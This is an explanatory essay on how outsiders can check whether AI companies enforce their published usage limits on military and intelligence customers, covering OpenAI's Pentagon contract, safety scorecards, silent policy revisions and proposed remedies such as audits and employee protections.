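On 2 March, after users had begun deleting ChatGPT in protest, OpenAI announced two new clauses. One bars intentional domestic surveillance, and the other specifies that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The new wording largely addresses Amodei's example, but Tillipman's objection to the word "intentionally" still applies because "deliberate" leaves the same gap.

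Publishing the extracts therefore led to a stricter contract within days, although nobody had accused the Pentagon of misusing OpenAI's models. Holding a company to account this way is far easier than proving a breach, because critics need only the published text.

#### What nobody outside can check

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published mentions the NSA, so readers can't tell whether the contract includes this assurance. They also may not learn of any later agreement with the NSA.

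OpenAI's classifiers and security-cleared staff should let it check far more than Anthropic could, but finding rare misuse among ordinary requests is difficult. As an invented example, suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable requests would flag nine violations and about 1,000 acceptable requests. Staff would have to read more than 100 flagged requests for each violation. Some violations would still be hard to recognise, because a single search can look innocent when it is part of a larger surveillance project.

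OpenAI would also have reasons not to publicise a violation it found. It says it could terminate the contract, but it would then lose the revenue and might face the kind of penalty Anthropic did. It could instead block the request and raise the matter privately. That might well protect the people under surveillance, but they would never hear about it.

### What scorecards measure

Researchers have tried to check AI companies' promises more systematically, usually by scoring what the companies publish about themselves.

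In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as safety testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the commitments too vague to score as written, so they turned 30 passages from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described.

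The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024 and so had about five months to publish anything relevant. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. For some, the low score is understandable because they mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

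A company can score low without having broken its promise. One that protects its weights carefully but keeps its methods secret gets zero, though it may have good security reasons for the secrecy. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish this evidence. A company can also break a promise in private without losing points. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. An investigation like the Guardian's therefore could not have lowered Microsoft's score, which was among the six highest.

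The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of safety work. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks an independent panel of experts to grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel can use companies' survey answers as well as published documents. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, so being graded may encourage some disclosure.

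The July 2026 edition covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers the danger of losing control of very powerful AI. The reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

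That last finding is more useful for accountability than the grades, because it compares a company with its own earlier promise. A grade combines many subjects, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Scorecards are also a poor test of usage restrictions. The White House indicators, for example, cover whether a company reports inappropriate uses of its models, but not whether it stops customers who pursue them.

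### When the company cannot see a breach

A company cannot report a breach it does not know about. The table compares what Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI could see of their military customers' work.

| Customer and product | What the company could see | What it could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | Storage volumes, bills and its own staff's messages, but by its own rule no customer files | Suspend services |
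| The Pentagon on Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor uses | Complain or sue |
| The Pentagon on OpenAI's cloud | Requests that pass through its classifiers, according to OpenAI | Block requests or end the contract |

Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual, but Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions a monitoring system in Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score. The system cannot block anything. Its scores may form a record that could help reveal forbidden uses, but Anthropic cannot see them.

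A supplier in this position has to ask what its customer is doing, which can put the supplier at risk. One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk was that an executive had questioned a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. This may discourage other suppliers from asking.

Classification makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a customer keeps to a company's published limits. The investigation into Unit 8200 depended on intelligence sources who talked and on documents leaked from a commercial company. An American official who leaked details of a classified AI system would risk prison. Outsiders may therefore never test a published limit in a classified setting as they tested Microsoft's, and a lack of known breaches would be weak evidence that the customer had kept to it.

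### When the rule has private exceptions or keeps changing

Even good evidence of how a customer uses a model may not show a breach, because the company may have granted that customer an exception. Anthropic's public page on exceptions mentioned only foreign intelligence analysis, while its Pentagon terms also allowed offensive cyber operations. If a reporter had discovered Claude in such an operation in January 2026, they might have accused the Pentagon of breaking a rule that did not apply to it. A company can also answer a true accusation by saying it had approved the use, and outsiders will struggle to find out when it did. Microsoft also admits that it occasionally gives customers special access beyond its standard terms, as it did for Israel in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

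Companies can also rewrite their rules. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how openly they do this in their safety frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through every public version he could find from 12 developers. For each important change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The companies' accounts of their revisions clearly identified about 36% of the important changes, hinted at 34% and left out 30%. These figures exclude revisions for which a company published a full marked-up text, as Anthropic has done for its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

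This pattern would be expected if companies prefer not to advertise retreats, but it does not prove intent. Staff who summarise changes may simply describe the new features they worked on. The method is also limited because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, although three repeat runs by the same model largely agreed with one another.

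Usage policies, which Zhu did not study, can have the same problem. In the change history for its code of conduct, Microsoft reports that in April 2025 it added a section on autonomous AI and revised the usage restrictions "accordingly", but it does not specify which restrictions it changed. Customers must follow the newest version, so someone who wants to prove a breach has to find out what the rule was at the time.

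### Proposed remedies

#### Putting the limits into law

Congress could ban a government use of AI directly, for example by requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. Contracts that permit "any lawful use" would then exclude the banned use, and an agency could not avoid the limit by switching suppliers, as Unit 8200 planned to do. Legislation would also address the complaint that a private company should not have a veto over the military, since elected representatives would have set the limit.

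The main objection is that governments interpret the laws that bind them, often in secret. Shoker cites the memos that the Bush administration used to justify torture. Just Security makes the same point about the phrase "lawful purposes", whose meaning can depend on classified legal opinions. Passing a law would also take much longer than updating a company's terms, and the law might not protect foreigners.

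Other countries' laws could fill part of that last gap. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German rules on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. Unit 8200 went ahead with Azure anyway, but the warning suggests the ministry took suppliers' legal duties seriously.

#### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessments of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. An auditor could confirm that a filter exists and works, and read contracts that the public can't.

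But an audit of the company alone would miss much of the evidence of misuse, because customers often hold it. Auditors who followed Microsoft's privacy rule would have had the same difficulty as Covington. Relaxing the rule would worry other customers, including those with good reason to keep their files from a foreign company.

For classified work, the auditor could be a government inspector with a security clearance. The inspector could wait until months after the events to examine a sample of the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, so the audit would not give Anthropic a say in any operation. The public would still have to trust an official from the same government, and might see only a short summary. But if the inspector reported finding no breaches in 5,000 sampled prompts, people would know more than they do now.

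#### Public notice of exceptions

Developers could publish a list of the exceptions they have granted, giving the type of customer and the permitted use but not the agency's name. Readers could then tell an approved exception from a breach.

Agencies would object that adversaries could learn from a public list of exceptions, and with so few possible customers, even an anonymous entry might identify one. Companies might also loosen the general rule so that nobody needs an exception, in which case the list would be complete but the policy would be weaker. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by requiring only yes-or-no answers about a few uses, or by delaying publication for a year or two.

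#### A list of every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every change to a commitment when they revise a framework. California already requires a justification for such revisions, but a company can write one in general terms without mentioning each promise it weakened. Extending the same duty to usage policies would take little work, since a company knows what it has edited. A long list could hide important changes among trivial ones, so the company would also need to say which commitments it had weakened. Outsiders can do some of this work. The Midas Project, a nonprofit Zhu describes, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

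Wang and colleagues also propose that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. A specific report would give employees, customers and journalists a claim to check, even though the company would be assessing itself.

#### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who can see both the rule and how a customer uses the product. Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel might have alerted its lawyers to the Unit 8200 contract sooner. But a report through that channel goes only to Microsoft, which decides what to do about it and whether to tell anyone. Employees would have another route if the law protected those who take evidence of a broken limit to a regulator. For classified work, that regulator would need a security clearance. Companies could reasonably object if the law also protected employees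 who disclosed customers' private files to the press.
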